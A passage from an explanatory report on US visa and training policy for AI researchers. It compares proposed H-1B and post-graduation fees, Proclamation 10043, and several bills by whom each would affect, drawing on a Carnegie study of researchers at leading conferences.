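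The general point has better support, because China became the leading workplace for AI researchers almost entirely by employing people it had trained itself. Even the most generous visa rules would leave the United States dependent on the researchers that other countries' universities produce.

Training more Americans would reliably add researchers, because so many stay. On average, each additional American graduate who reached the conference would add 0.89 of a researcher to the US workforce, compared with only about 0.21 for each additional Chinese graduate. But a Chinese student who has already come to America for a doctorate is nearly as likely to stay as an American, since about 83% of recent Chinese doctoral graduates in science and engineering stayed for at least five years.

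To match China through training alone, the United States would need about 740 more of its own graduates in the sample, an increase of 54%, even if China's number did not grow. A student who starts college in autumn 2027 will normally graduate in 2031 and may not publish at a leading conference until a year or two into a doctorate, so a government that starts now should expect results in the mid-2030s.

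Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill, the HIRE Act, combines training with recruitment. It would raise the basic H-1B limit from 65,000 to 130,000 and put more money into science teaching in American schools. The larger limit could help AI researchers within a year or two, much sooner than better science teaching would.

These bills all predate the Carnegie study, so none draws on it. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

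### Which measures would reach these researchers

The main visa restrictions affect different researchers at different points in their careers, though people on both sides of the debate tend to speak of them as a single policy.

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Proclamation 10043 | Chinese citizens with links the order covers who want to study or do research in America | Researchers of other nationalities; Chinese citizens coming on work visas |
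| Stop CCP VISAs Act | All Chinese citizens seeking student visas | Everyone else, and Chinese citizens with green cards |
| Fixed terms for students (completed July 2026) | Nearly all foreign doctoral students | People on work visas or with green cards |
| $70,000 fee to work after graduation (proposed) | New foreign graduates of American universities | People who trained abroad |
| $103,265 H-1B fee (proposed) | Companies hiring under the annual cap | Universities; people on O-1 visas |
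| Keep STEM Talent Act | Foreigners with advanced American degrees and a job offer | Students who cannot get a visa to begin with |

Repealing Proclamation 10043 would not help the roughly 1,050 foreign-educated researchers in the United States who studied outside China, unless they are Chinese citizens with links the order covers. It would matter most to people who never got into the country and so are missing from the American count. Cancelling the H-1B fee would help Indian and Chinese researchers equally, but only once they had a company job to go to.

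The $70,000 fee could affect more of these researchers than either. Most foreign students who want to stay start by working for a year or more after graduation, and for those with new doctorates this is often a first post at a company or university. If both proposed fees took effect, a company that hired a researcher straight after her doctorate and later moved her to an H-1B could face charges of $173,265, assuming it paid both. A university would not have to pay the H-1B fee but might still face the $70,000 fee.

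Changes to internships could affect students even sooner. In August 2026 the administration restricted internships for international students, and some universities, including UCLA and Berkeley, paused certain applications for work authorisation, according to CNA's *Trump administration restricts internships for international students* (2026). Internships are one of the main ways doctoral students get to know American AI companies. Yang Zhilin interned and still went home, but for others an internship leads to a job that keeps them in the country.

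Most of these measures affect students and recent graduates, part of the group that Li, in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, expected to become less mobile. A professor with a green card would see little change in her own status, but she might find it harder to recruit people for her laboratory.

Exempting top AI researchers from the H-1B fee sounds like an easy compromise because it would cost the government little. If a tenth of the roughly 5,700 at the conference needed a new H-1B each year, waiving the fee for them would give up about $59 million, less than 1% of the $8.8 billion a year the government expects to raise.

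The hard part of exempting researchers from the six-figure fee is deciding who qualifies. The O-1 visa already serves established researchers, but few students could get one. Officials could exempt anyone with a paper at a leading conference, which is how the Carnegie study defines a top researcher, but applicants would then have a reason to seek authorship on other people's papers to avoid the fee.
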